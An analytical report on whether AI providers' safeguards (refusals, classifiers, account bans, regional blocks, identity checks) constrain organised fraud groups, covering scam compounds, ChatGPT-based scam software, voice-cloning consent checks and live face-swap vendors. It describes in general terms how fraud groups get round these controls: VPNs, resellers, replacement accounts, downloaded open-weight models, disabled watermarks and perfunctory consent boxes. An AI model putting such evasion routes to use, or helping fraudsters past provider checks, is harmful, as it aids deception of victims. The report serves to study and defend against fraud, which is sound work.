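# Do AI providers' safeguards constrain organised fraud?

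## How does organised fraud work, and which controls do AI providers hold?

Organised fraud is deception for profit run as a business, with managers, divided labour and quotas. Its workers write to or phone strangers, pose as lovers, brokers or police officers, and persuade them to pay. It is one of the most lucrative forms of organised crime. An estimate in *Scam Centres* (2026), by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), a research organisation in Geneva, puts its 2024 takings above US$1 trillion. Most of the work is conversation, and generative AI models, which produce text, speech and images on request, can do much of it.

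A provider is a company that runs an AI model and offers free or paid access to it. Providers forbid fraud and enforce the rule with provider-side safeguards, the controls they apply to their own service: refusals, automated screening, investigations, account bans, regional blocks and identity checks. But a fraud group that loses access to one provider can try another, buy access through a middleman or run a model on its own machines. The safeguards' effect on organised fraud therefore depends on these alternatives as well as on the controls themselves.

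### A business with suppliers

*A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026), written for GI-TOC, is the widest recent survey. Its unit of analysis is the scam centre, meaning the site or team from which a group works. It draws on ten commissioned case studies and on interviews with scammers, police and prosecutors. Amerhauser and Goodwin acknowledge that secrecy makes systematic data collection hard, so the survey is better evidence of which forms exist than of how common each is.

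They attribute the spread of scam centres to the low cost of entry. Unlike a drug network, a fraud operation doesn't have to ship goods or hold territory. Its manager needs premises, an internet connection, workers, access to the banking system and, in many places, an arrangement with whoever holds local power.

The workers arrive by different routes. According to Amerhauser and Goodwin, many in Brazil join through Telegram job groups, believing that they are going into telemarketing. In Southeast Asia, traffickers have forced some 300,000 people into scam compounds, guarded sites where workers carry out online fraud. INTERPOL (2025) found that people trafficked into scam centres worldwide came from 66 countries. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in the Cambodian border city of Poipet that advertised "chatter" jobs with flights, meals and visas included.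 The same group kept records of its employees' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines.

New workers need little skill because the group gives them scripts. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a Malaysian survivor of a compound in Myanmar said that staff copied and pasted scripted dialogue and also received long training in how to give a target "emotional value". Nigerian networks share "formats", which are blueprints that have worked before, and teach them in seminars. Many Turkish centres run around the clock, with 20 to 50 people working shifts to match their victims' time zones.

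Workers' pay and rank depend on which part of the fraud they handle. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans that survivors sketched and staffing data that its personnel department confirmed. About 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust. The other 13% took the money, laundered it, ran technical systems or handled general management. These proportions come from one division, but insiders from other compounds described the same handover from junior to senior staff.

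Much of the rest comes from outside suppliers, a trade that police and researchers call crime-as-a-service. One survivor said a copied investment website, with versions for laptop, tablet and phone, cost a little over US$200. Amerhauser and Goodwin found 100,000 German telephone numbers on sale for as little as €5, while full identity records for the same number of Germans cost €500,000. To launder money, groups pay people for the use of their bank accounts, known as mule accounts. In Colombia, money rarely stays in one for more than five minutes. In Southeast Asia, "gateway" companies charge a fee to connect scam operations with professional launderers, who often move the money on as cryptocurrency. Groups that already buy their data, websites and banking this way have practice in replacing suppliers, and they can treat an AI model as another purchase.

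### Compounds, cells and app studios

The guarded compound is the best-known and largest form of organised fraud. KK Park, on Myanmar's border with Thailand, covered 210 hectares and held about 30,000 people in November 2024. Separate companies managed its six zones, and fraud syndicates leased or bought space inside them. By January 2026 its demolition was almost complete, though experts told Amerhauser and Goodwin that the crackdown was largely for show. New compounds have since appeared further inland.

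By contrast, many Nigerian groups work from a rented house or flat, called a "Hustle Kingdom", where a "chairman" pays the rent, feeds the workers, assigns each of them a type of fraud and usually keeps 70% of the takings. In South Africa, Nigerian confraternities (secretive criminal brotherhoods, the largest being Black Axe) divide the work among cells of up to about six people. Each cell can draw on the scripts, forged papers and technical help of an international organisation, and investigators told the survey that the cells make up for their small numbers with technology, including deepfakes. Other groups lease ordinary offices, and some in Brazil move on within weeks, before the police find them.

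Colombia's prison groups are among the simplest fraud operations. Inmates make the calls on smuggled phones, and guards take about half the profit. The survey found no evidence that these groups use AI, so AI providers' controls cannot affect them.

The fake-app studio is at the opposite extreme from a compound because it used the model to replace most of its workers, not just to help them write. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based company that built more than 20 dating apps with Claude, Anthropic's model, and then used Claude to play people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 artificial personas talked with at least 25,000 users, who had to buy in-app coins to keep matching and messaging. The apps promised real people only, but the studio hired roughly one person for every three personas, mainly for the live video calls that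 Claude could not make.

### One romance-baiting case, from first message to last payment

In romance baiting, scammers build an intimate relationship with a victim by message, then steer the victim into a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed 145 insiders and five victims, divide the scam into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker. The following composite case draws on those accounts.

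The Hook begins when a man gets a text that seems meant for somebody else, and he replies. The sender is a junior worker using a profile registered with a bought identity (US$70 to 100). During the chat, the worker collects his name, age, job, city, family, hobbies, daily routine and investment experience, and the team uses the answers to decide whether he is worth the time. People with little money or persistent doubts drop out at this point. If he passes, the worker suggests moving to an encrypted app, where the first platform's moderators can no longer see the exchange. A text model could write the opening messages in many variants and languages, and an image model could supply the profile pictures.

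The Line lasts weeks or months. The victim believes he is talking to a woman in her thirties who is successful in the beauty industry. One survivor said her group chose this persona because most men ask few questions about that trade. The woman writes every day, shares his interests and lets slip that she invests a little. Text generation can help most at this stage because it takes up most of the hours. Scammers could also use a cloned voice for a spoken message. When he asks to see her, they can use face-swapping software for a short video call, though some groups use a human stand-in instead.

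In the Sinker, a senior operator takes over. The man puts a small sum into a trading platform that the group controls, sees a profit and often manages to withdraw some of it, which convinces him. The operator then asks for larger deposits, always urgently. When the man tries to take his money out, the group cites a fee, a frozen account or a "system error", and demands a further payment each time. The fraud ends when he has nothing left or stops answering, often after losing tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Groups use AI-generated documents at this stage. OpenAI found that the Poipet group used ChatGPT to make images of passports, legal notices, stock-purchase confirmations and a cryptocurrency trading screen. The group's best people still handle the conversation, because a mistake now would waste weeks of grooming.

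So AI could be used at every stage, but unevenly. Controls on text models mostly affect the long, cheap, repetitive work of the Hook and the Line, while controls on image and voice models mostly affect the few moments when a victim asks for proof.

### The controls, in the order a user meets them

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers. Every request passes through them, whether it comes from the provider's own app or through an API, the interface a customer's software uses to call the model. All the controls below except refusal depend on this.

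Sign-up comes first. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that using the service from an unsupported country may lead to a block or suspension, and that the company will not accept payment methods from outside its list. Geography is a poor guide to fraud, though. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* lists Cambodia among the supported locations, and researchers have identified more than 200 compounds there. A know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies who the customer is, would seem a closer fit, but providers apply it selectively. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a request for a government photo ID, and possibly a live selfie, in "a few use cases" and during integrity checks. OpenAI asks for such proof "occasionally", in the wording of OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

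Once a user has access, the next control is the model itself, which providers train to refuse harmful requests. That training can act only on what the conversation reveals. A request for a warmer tone in a message to a friend reveals almost nothing, unlike a request for a forged passport.

Providers run classifiers alongside the model. These are automated screens that label a message, a conversation or a whole account as likely misuse. Depending on the provider's settings, they can stop a reply or flag the account for review.

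The closer look is an investigation by staff, which can begin with a tip from outside the company. OpenAI began investigating the Poipet group after a lead from WhatsApp. Its investigators could then connect dating personas, threats made in the name of the police, forged papers, and a ledger of what the workers owed their employer. No single request showed this combination, and a table of salary deductions would look like ordinary office work on its own.

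A ban usually follows, although Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists warnings and suspensions as milder options. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals in that period and reversed 42,000 bans. The total covers violations of every kind, so it doesn't measure how much fraud there was. One operator may also hold many accounts.

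Last, the provider can share what it learned. OpenAI sent indicators from the Poipet case to other companies and to the authorities. In the dating-app case, Anthropic alerted the other AI companies whose models the studio used for pictures and suggested replies, and told Apple and Google how the apps had got through store review. If Anthropic had only banned the studio, the studio could have kept using the other companies' models.

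Almost all of these controls disappear with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without further permission from the developer. The developer no longer sees the requests, so it has no accounts to screen, investigate or close, and no leads to share. Only refusal remains, because it is trained into the parameters, and anyone who has the file can retrain the model to refuse less. In a surveillance case, Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone-monitoring platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished platform ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it.

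Resellers sell access to a hosted model through accounts they control, often without permission. The provider still runs the model, so its refusals and classifiers still work, but its sign-up checks apply to the reseller, not to the fraud group buying the access.

### What it would mean to constrain a fraud group

A control can constrain a group in four ways. It can deny a capability, so that a team with no Arabic speaker and no other means of translation stops writing to Arabic speakers. It can degrade the capability, so that the messages still go out but read worse and fool fewer people. It can add friction, meaning cost or delay, so that the group keeps the capability but pays for new accounts, retrains its staff or loses a week. And it can expose the group by leaving evidence with a company that can give it to investigators.

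Unlike the other three effects, exposure does not need a refusal. The Poipet group exposed itself largely through requests that ChatGPT had fulfilled, including those involving the personnel records. Denial and exposure can conflict, since a provider that blocks a group at the first suspicious message learns little about who is behind it, while one that waits lets the fraud continue.

The size of the effect of denial, degradation and friction depends on the comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that a worker can keep up 30 conversations with a good hosted model, 27 with the best replacement the group can find, and 10 with no AI at all. Closing the group's accounts then removes three conversations per worker, and the group has to spend money and time on the switch. A comparison with no AI would put the loss at 20. The test of a safeguard is therefore what the group can do after its best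 substitution, meaning its best switch to another model, another supplier or a human worker.

The best substitute for a provider's model also differs from group to group. A compound with its own software team can run a downloaded model, and it has hundreds of workers who can write the messages themselves. A studio that depends on thousands of automated personas has no such workforce, so losing a good model could hurt it far more, unless another provider's model works as well. A substitute that writes equally well may leave more evidence behind, or none, so the risk of exposure needs to be compared separately.

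## Which text models do fraud groups use, and why those?

Fraud groups mostly used ChatGPT, often the free version, at least in Southeast Asia's scam compounds up to 2025. The best evidence comes from interviews by Gressel and colleagues, in which all 34 insiders who were asked about AI reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Insiders also described strict instructions to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

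### Who the insiders were

The 34 were among 145 insiders whom the researchers interviewed between 2022 and 2025. Of the 145, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own field contacts, and chose only people who were physically safe and stable enough to talk. To protect them, the researchers took notes during and just after each conversation instead of recording it.

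They then sorted the notes into themes. Two researchers separately coded a shared subset and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That score is good, but it shows only that the two understood the notes in the same way. Survivors may still have misremembered, and a junior worker may not have known why a manager chose one tool over another.

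The team added detailed questions about AI in late 2024, so the AI findings rest on 34 people rather than 145. If the 34 were a random sample, a unanimous answer would make it unlikely that more than about 8% of workers did not use ChatGPT. But the researchers chose people they could reach safely, and they don't say how many compounds or companies the 34 came from. Workers from the same office would mostly be reporting one manager's decision. The dates are also slightly uncertain, because the paper's appendix places all 145 interviews in 2022–2024, while its main text has the AI interviews running into 2025.

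### The copy-and-paste routine

After weeks of training, workers copied text into ChatGPT and pasted the result into the victim's chat. Thirty of the 34 said they reached it through a VPN, which hides a user's location by routing traffic through a server elsewhere. Gressel and colleagues don't say why. A VPN can bypass a provider's regional block, but it can also bypass local censorship or hide a compound from anyone watching its traffic.

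The workers used the model in three main ways. They gave it rough drafts or clumsy translations to rewrite in a chosen style, such as that of an "upper-class professional". They translated messages into languages including Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. They also pasted in a victim's latest messages, or the whole conversation, and asked for a fitting reply. Gressel and colleagues class this work as routine, a term they use for practices found in at least 75% of the 34 interviews.

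Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan survivor, described much the same routine to Reuters, in a story that Insurance Journal ran as *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025). He spent four months in KK Park, where many of the hundreds of forced workers in his room used the free version of ChatGPT. Okindo wrote to American estate agents, posing as a Texas cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean farmer who had grown rich on cryptocurrency, and used ChatGPT for the local expressions. When an agent asked about cryptocurrency or the housing market in some American town, he copied the question into ChatGPT and sent back a credible answer.

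Reuters couldn't verify every detail of Okindo's story, but an anti-trafficking group involved in his rescue confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from compounds. His story also broadly matched what about a dozen other forced workers had told Reuters. Two Burmese men described using ChatGPT in other compounds. One said that its poems and flirtatious messages let him court dozens of people at once.

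### What people still did themselves

More ambitious uses were rarer. Gressel and colleagues found three of them in fewer than 35% of the 34 interviews: generating many versions of the "wrong number" greeting, sharing collections of successful prompts, and having one worker use the model to answer several victims at once. No insider described a group that had fully automated the Line, let alone a whole scam. Insiders said the main barrier was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model through an API.

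The paper's abstract describes 87% of scam labour as conversational work "readily susceptible to automation". That figure is the share of Hook and Line staff, whose jobs were largely chatting, in the one Myanmar division that the researchers mapped. It doesn't measure how much of that chatting a model did, or could do without supervision. There is also little reason to expect the same proportion in a six-person cell.

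Insiders thought the Sinker too critical to automate because the operator has to improvise, read the victim's mood and respond to resistance immediately. Senior staff handle this stage while colleagues run the fake trading platform and launder the money. The study's codebook lists 127 of the 145 insiders as describing systematic handovers, but the main text attributes the point about senior specialists to all 145.

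If juniors use ChatGPT for the friendly part and a senior person asks for the money without it, the provider never sees the most incriminating messages. But groups don't always divide the work this way. Okindo, a forced worker with a quota of two deposits a day, used ChatGPT to improvise new approaches, some of which drew more money from people whom scammers had already defrauded. The Poipet group also used ChatGPT to make its forged documents.

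### Models inside scam software

Some workers don't open ChatGPT themselves because their software calls the model for them. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), written for C4ADS, a security research nonprofit in Washington, examined two sets of these tools. Working with the Associated Press (AP), C4ADS interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines about what they used, then downloaded selected programs and searched their code to find which models they used.

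One of the tools, KT Smart Translation, lets a worker log in to accounts on 14 social media platforms and write to people in more than 100 languages. It can translate with ChatGPT, Google Translate, DeepL or South Korea's Papago. It also has a role-play chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. A worker can give this chatbot knowledge of a profession, which it retains, and it suggests replies in character. A second chatbot runs on Google's Gemini. Both answer in Chinese by default, and supervisors can have any conversation translated into Chinese.

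The AP's investigation, published with FRONTLINE, shows how many people a worker can reach with such software. In ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a Malayalam speaker from southern India, recalls posing as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman to more than 100 people in a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show some 50,000 targets in one month, including people in Kurdistan and Georgia. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026) identifies his software as KT and the site as the Tai Chang compound in Myanmar. It also notes that the dates of his captivity are undisclosed, so the June 2026 story may describe an earlier period.

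The second set of tools came from the company 007TG. Its SCRM Champion tool drafts automatic replies through OpenAI's API and Dify, a platform that lets developers switch between models. Across both sets, ChatGPT was the most prominent model and Gemini came next, according to The Journal's *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*. A blockchain analysis commissioned by the AP found that buyers of the tools had taken in tens of millions of dollars.

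A third product, 007TG's CloudSeven, comes closest here to showing a move towards other models. Managers use it to watch employees' screens and produce reports on their behaviour. Its code contains connections to more than 20 models and suppliers, including Claude, Mistral, Meta's Llama and the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao. Di Girolamo points out that a user who lost access to one could easily switch to another. Software that made this possible was therefore on sale before 007TG shut down in December 2025. But a connection in the code doesn't prove that any compound used it, and these tools also have legitimate customers, so CloudSeven doesn't show that fraud groups had left ChatGPT.

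### The fear of Chinese models

Gressel and colleagues don't say how many of the 34 mentioned the instruction to avoid Chinese models, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the finding about ChatGPT. The instruction is still plausible, because Chinese syndicates run most of the compounds and Chinese police pursue them abroad. Cambodia extradited the alleged scam boss Chen Zhi to China, and Chinese authorities seized the website of a tool linked to 007TG's in late 2025. A trafficked worker in Sihanoukville, Cambodia, described similar caution about the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Because of WeChat's strict rules, his team persuaded victims to move to QQ, another Chinese app, and then to foreign encrypted apps.

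In 2024, someone advertised for an engineer to build SCRM Champion, which was to work with iFlytek and Youdao, two Chinese translation services, as well as ChatGPT and DeepL. So despite this caution, at least one supplier to the industry expected its customers to accept some Chinese-made language tools.

Surveillance is also a reason to avoid Chinese models only when using them sends data to a company in China. Typing into DeepSeek's own chatbot does this, but downloading DeepSeek's parameters and running them on the group's own computers doesn't. The published interviews don't distinguish between the two, so it's unclear whether managers considered running the model themselves and rejected it, or never thought of it.

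If the insiders were right about the motive, the managers chose between providers partly based on the risk of exposure. They worried that a Chinese company might pass information to the Chinese state, and apparently worried less about OpenAI, although it also shares leads with the authorities.

### Why use a provider that forbids fraud?

The simplest explanation for why all the workers reported using ChatGPT daily is that its safeguards rarely got in the way. Requests to rewrite or translate text look innocent, and the filters that Gressel and colleagues tested caught none of their romance-baiting dialogues. But the reports of daily use rule out only a lasting loss of access among these workers' groups. A worker who lost an account one day and had another the next would still have reported using ChatGPT every day. The paper doesn't count refusals or closed accounts, so it can't show how much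 the safeguards hindered the groups.

Convenience explains more of the pattern. ChatGPT had a free version that needed no technical staff and handled many languages, and having to use a VPN didn't deter the workers. The insiders who called AI more expensive than people, despite using it all day, were talking about the API, which a group needs if it wants software to replace its workers. A free account was enough to help the workers write, so giving captive workers free ChatGPT was probably the cheapest option.

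Insiders named cost as the main obstacle to automation, which is modest evidence that safeguards weren't what held it back. The evidence is only modest because the groups had run small API tests at most, and a provider would have far more to notice if an operation sent thousands of conversations through one account.

The interviews give the least support to the final possible explanation, that the substitutes were worse. Managers reportedly objected to Chinese models for political reasons, and nobody is on record complaining about their quality. Cost could also explain why these groups didn't run their own models. If API access seemed expensive compared with coerced labour, buying computers and paying someone to maintain a model probably did too, at least while free accounts were available. The absence of self-run models is therefore poor evidence that they would have served the groups badly.

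If a compound were banned from ChatGPT, its workers could go back to their old scripts. Translating without software would be harder, since few people can write in both Kurdish and Georgian, but KT already offered three translation services besides ChatGPT.

The most likely explanation is that these groups chose their text models for convenience, and the safeguards interfered too little to outweigh it. OpenAI's controls had not prevented these groups from getting a text model. It is unclear from the interviews how much time and money the groups lost because of the controls.

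### After the interviews

The interviews cover only Southeast Asia, one of the four regions in Amerhauser and Goodwin's survey, and they stop in 2025. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes bans on ChatGPT accounts belonging to networks that probably operated from Nigeria as well as Cambodia and Myanmar. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the Poipet group had been using the model for personas, translation and messages, much as the 34 insiders had described. OpenAI can see only its own users, so it would have lost sight of any group that had moved to DeepSeek or to a model on its own machines.

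Interviews can reveal uses that providers miss. The AP and FRONTLINE spoke to three dozen current and former scammers from 19 countries and also found mainly ChatGPT and Gemini in the specialised software, according to Altoona Mirror's *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026). This supports Gressel and colleagues, but it shouldn't count as separate confirmation of Di Girolamo's findings, because the AP and C4ADS analysed the software together.

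The insiders' account of automation has become outdated faster than the rest of their account. By April 2026, the dating-app studio that Anthropic banned was using Claude for most of its chats. The studio hired its employees, so its labour costs differed from those of a compound with captive workers. It too had chosen an American model.

Scam compounds may now have a stronger financial reason to use AI models. Gressel and colleagues expected police pressure to make coerced labour less viable and push groups towards automation. Cambodia began a year-long crackdown in July 2025, and Le (2026), in *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread*, found operators rebuilding on a smaller scale in countries including Myanmar, Vietnam, Timor-Leste and Pakistan, and recruiting experienced workers through Telegram. Workers who can choose their employer cost more than prisoners,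 which makes paid access to an AI model relatively cheaper. But recruiters were still looking for people in late October 2026. One advertisement offered a "model" in Pakistan US$4,000 to 5,000 a month for shifts from 9pm to 9am. Moses Ngeth, a Cambodian security analyst who has read thousands of these advertisements, associates such terms with video calls in romance scams.

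## Where do cloned voices, swapped faces and forged documents come from?

Cloned voices, swapped faces and forged documents come mostly from small vendors and from components that anyone can download. The large AI companies matter less here than they do for text. Commercial voice services could refuse to clone a stranger's voice, but in a 2025 test, four of six leading services only asked users to declare that they had consent. Live face swaps come from specialists who advertise to scammers on Telegram and will send somebody to install the software. ChatGPT has made forged passports for scammers, but forgers can also buy kits designed to get past banks' identity checks.

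### How a short recording becomes a voice

Developers train a voice-cloning model on transcribed recordings of many speakers. The model learns how text corresponds to sound and how voices differ in pitch, timbre, accent and rhythm. To clone one person's voice, the software extracts these features from a short sample and generates new sentences that share them. A few seconds of audio can be enough because the model has already learned the general patterns of speech. A related technique, voice conversion, changes an operator's own speech into the target's voice during a call.

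Only some frauds need a cloned voice. A caller who pretends to be somebody's grandson or boss must sound like that person, but a scammer playing an invented businesswoman in a romance-baiting scam can use any plausible synthetic voice. Many speech services offer such voices ready-made, and controls on cloning don't apply to them.

A commercial service can intervene against impersonation at several points. It can ask customers for evidence that the speaker agreed to have their voice cloned. It can also block the cloning of politicians' and celebrities' voices, but this doesn't help when a scammer imitates a victim's relative who isn't famous. Payment records give investigators a name to start from, although suppliers to scam compounds also sell ways to pay. Di Girolamo found that the 007TG suite included an affiliated service that issued virtual payment cards in batches. The company can also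 keep logs or hide a watermark in its audio so that it can trace a recording to an account, but someone who received a fake call from a "relative" may not have a recording.

### Six services and their consent checks

In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested whether six companies effectively stopped customers from cloning the voice of someone who hadn't agreed. The companies were Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify, and all six offered cloning free or at low cost. The testers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from existing audio, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

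Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* criticises ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify for failing to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. These four companies let testers clone a voice after ticking a box or making a similar declaration that they had the right to use it. Resemble AI required audio recorded in real time, but the testers easily got round this. Descript required a recording of a specific consent statement.

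Accounts of the Descript result differ a little. IT Brew relays Consumer Reports' view that a user could easily bypass the statement, while NBC Miami calls it "somewhat effective" and hard to falsify without help from another cloning service. The accounts are compatible because Descript's check was better than the others but depended on what its competitors allowed. Four of them allowed almost anything, so a single strict company can't close this market.

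The test showed that in early 2025 an impersonator could get a commercial clone without consent, at little or no cost. It covered only the cloning itself, so it can't show how long a fraud group would have kept its account afterwards, or whether any group had used these six services.

The companies then came under some pressure. More than 75,000 people signed a petition asking the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, to act, according to Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and a fourth company, VEED, to ask what they were doing to keep scammers out, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). By then ElevenLabs had partnered with Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection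 company, as Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reported in the same month as the test. Better detection may help a bank or a phone company recognise a cloned voice, but it doesn't establish whether the speaker consented to the cloning.

The most specific complaint is about Speechify. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) and law students at UCLA asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate it for offering voice cloning with "virtually no meaningful safeguards". This is an allegation by campaigners about one company, and the other five may have changed how they work since March 2025. Still, the complaint suggests that bad publicity alone didn't fix the problem across the market.

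### Voice models on the user's own computer

A group that downloads a voice model doesn't need any of these companies' permission. Resemble AI itself released a downloadable model, Chatterbox, in May 2025. It has about half a billion parameters and can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. In a listening comparison that Resemble AI publicised, more people preferred Chatterbox to ElevenLabs than the reverse. Chatterbox watermarks its output, but users who run it on their own machines can disable the watermark.

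Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS in January 2026. Its developers say it can clone a voice from three seconds of audio, in ten languages. The larger version has 1.7 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 3.4 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an ordinary gaming graphics card. The hardware therefore wouldn't stop a group that already runs an office full of computers.

It is harder to say how convincing these clones are in a real fraud. The claims about quality come from developers, who generally test on clean recordings and don't measure how often a clone deceives a relative. A fraudster may also get by with a worse clone than a studio would need, because a phone line removes much of the detail in a voice and the caller can keep the conversation short.

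Microsoft's experience with VibeVoice, a speech model, shows how little a developer can do after release. Microsoft published the model in August 2025 and withdrew the code within weeks, after finding that people were using it in ways the company hadn't intended. By then users had made copies, which stayed online.

Scammers don't necessarily have to set up such a model themselves. Eric Huber, who investigates criminal groups for TD Bank, showed several tools used in scam compounds at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. One was Editone, an app with built-in voice cloning that suggests replies after a worker loads a victim's profile and an invented persona (Witts, 2026, *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams*). Cloning has therefore reached the scammers' ordinary software, but Witts doesn't identify the model or say whether a provider hosts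 it, so it's unclear whether any company could cut off access.

### Haotian AI and the live face swap

Live face-swapping software gives scammers a cheaper alternative to the human "models" who take their video calls. Another worker can sit at the camera while the victim sees somebody else. For each frame of video, the software finds the operator's face, works out its angle and expression, generates the chosen face in the same position and blends it into the picture. At 30 frames a second, it has about 33 milliseconds per frame, so it needs a fast graphics card. The operator still has to do the talking, and their general shape can't differ too much from that of the person the victim sees.

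The best-documented product is Haotian AI, from a company that says it is headquartered in Phnom Penh. 404 Media's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World* describes the first hands-on test by a journalist. The reporter, Joseph Cox, got a copy after weeks of messaging its Chinese-speaking sellers. On a Microsoft Teams call, he saw his own face on another man's body, including the stubble and the bags under his eyes. The swapped face stayed convincing when the man pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin. The software also works with WhatsApp, Zoom, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube.

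A Chinese retelling, Huxiu's *“崩老头”屹立在AI 风口之上* (2026), adds that the sellers built Cox's face from a selfie on the day he sent it. When the operator spread his fingers in front of his face, the features could warp, and an eyeball might suddenly bulge. Hong Kong's police had told people to ask a suspicious caller to wave a hand in front of the face, and Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI*, a post on a fraud-prevention blog, describes advertisements promising that the software would pass such tests. On Cox's evidence the promise was partly true, since the software worked when the operator touched his face but could fail when he spread his fingers in front of it.

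Automated detection did worse. Xception, a deepfake detector with a reported accuracy of 89.1%, classed nearly all the Haotian samples as genuine. Other detectors might have caught them, but people on WhatsApp calls don't usually have a detector to use.

Huxiu gives the price as US$1,998 a year, plus US$498 for a custom face. The total is between half and two-thirds of the monthly pay that the recruiter in Pakistan offered a human model. Frank on Fraud reports earlier prices of US$1,200 to US$9,900, but these were probably for different packages and don't establish a trend. The buyer also needs a high-end gaming graphics card and somebody to operate the software. The software hasn't made human models redundant, since recruiters still advertise for them.

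Haotian AI's wallets have received more than US$4 million since October 2023. Huxiu divides that total by the annual fee to estimate nearly 2,000 customers. The true number would be lower if some customers renewed or bought custom faces or more expensive packages, and higher if investigators missed some wallets. In either case, the vendor's income is tiny compared with that of cryptocurrency scams. In *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, Burns Koven (2026), head of cyber threat intelligence at the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, gave the US Senate an estimate of US$17 billion for such scams in 2025 alone. Groups with that kind of income could afford to pay much more for a tool that saves a faltering scam.

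Haotian AI's advertising strongly suggests that the company knows what its customers do. One message promoted the software as a remedy for chats that lack authenticity and trust. 404 Media found the sellers demonstrating how to impersonate at least one American police department. In April 2026 the company added a service for getting through facial verification checks that require the user to blink, nod or turn their head.

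### What the vendor adds to free software

404 Media concluded that Haotian AI's product is probably based on open-source face-swapping tools, whose code anyone may download and adapt. Huxiu reports that security specialists who took the program apart found many such components, although the company has boasted of a research team of hundreds of programmers. Customers are mainly paying for someone to combine the components, keep them up to date and make them work on a particular computer. Haotian AI's staff install the program remotely, and in parts of Cambodia they visit customers in person.

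In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) study online cybercrime communities using a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages. They describe how criminal tools that were hard to use created a second market in helping customers use them, until sellers found it more profitable to sell the tool and the help together as a service. They also argue that cybercriminals rarely invent advanced technology and are much better at adapting what industry and universities have made. They studied the wider cybercrime underground rather than the managed fraud groups that run compounds, but Haotian AI closely fits their description.

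Large AI providers receive no requests they could refuse in this supply chain, because the software runs on the customer's computer. Hardware isn't much of a bottleneck either. Recorded Future's *How Huione Marketplace Is Reshaping Global Fraud* notes that some vendors of face- and voice-changing tools list components under US sanctions in their specifications. But the consumer graphics cards that one seller recommended for an advanced face-swapping tool are widely available through informal channels.

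The specialist vendor is a bottleneck for groups without technical staff, who depend on it to install and update the software. A compound with its own software team could assemble something similar from the open components, though probably with more trouble and worse results. Even groups that need a vendor have several to choose from. Huxiu cites a United Nations count of more than ten vendors selling deepfake software to scam groups on Southeast Asian Telegram markets.

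Some of those vendors may be run by the same people under different names. TEHTRIS's *Deepfake-as-a-Service* (2025) links Haotian AI to a "twin" brand, FaceWap AI, which sold similar products and used the same financial services. TEHTRIS is a security company with its own products to sell, and its more dramatic claims, such as chatbots that remove the need for human scammers, seem to draw heavily on Haotian AI's marketing. The report is more useful on what outsiders can observe. TEHTRIS found a network of Telegram groups for demonstrations, sales and customer support, several web domains, and a shopfront in Phnom Penh that appears on Google Maps.

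They also traced the payments, many of which went through Huione Guarantee, a marketplace that held the buyer's cryptocurrency until the buyer confirmed delivery, so strangers could trade without trusting each other. Deposits often ranged from about US$200 to US$9,000. The vendor moved them on quickly and kept changing its wallets. Huxiu reports that by 2026 the vendor accepted payment only through Tron, a cryptocurrency network. According to Di Girolamo, Tron carried more than half of all illegal cryptocurrency activity in 2024.

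Haotian AI therefore relied on Telegram and on a marketplace, and both were open to pressure. Telegram removed thousands of Huione Guarantee's channels, and Huione announced that it was closing. RUSI, a British security think tank, calls this closer to a rebranding, since Huione directed merchants to Tudou Guarantee, a market in which it held a large stake. Burns Koven likewise found vendors advertising elsewhere with their operations "largely uninterrupted". Haotian AI, which had used Huione in early 2025, also survived, and a year later it was launching new services to Telegram groups with more than 10,000 members.

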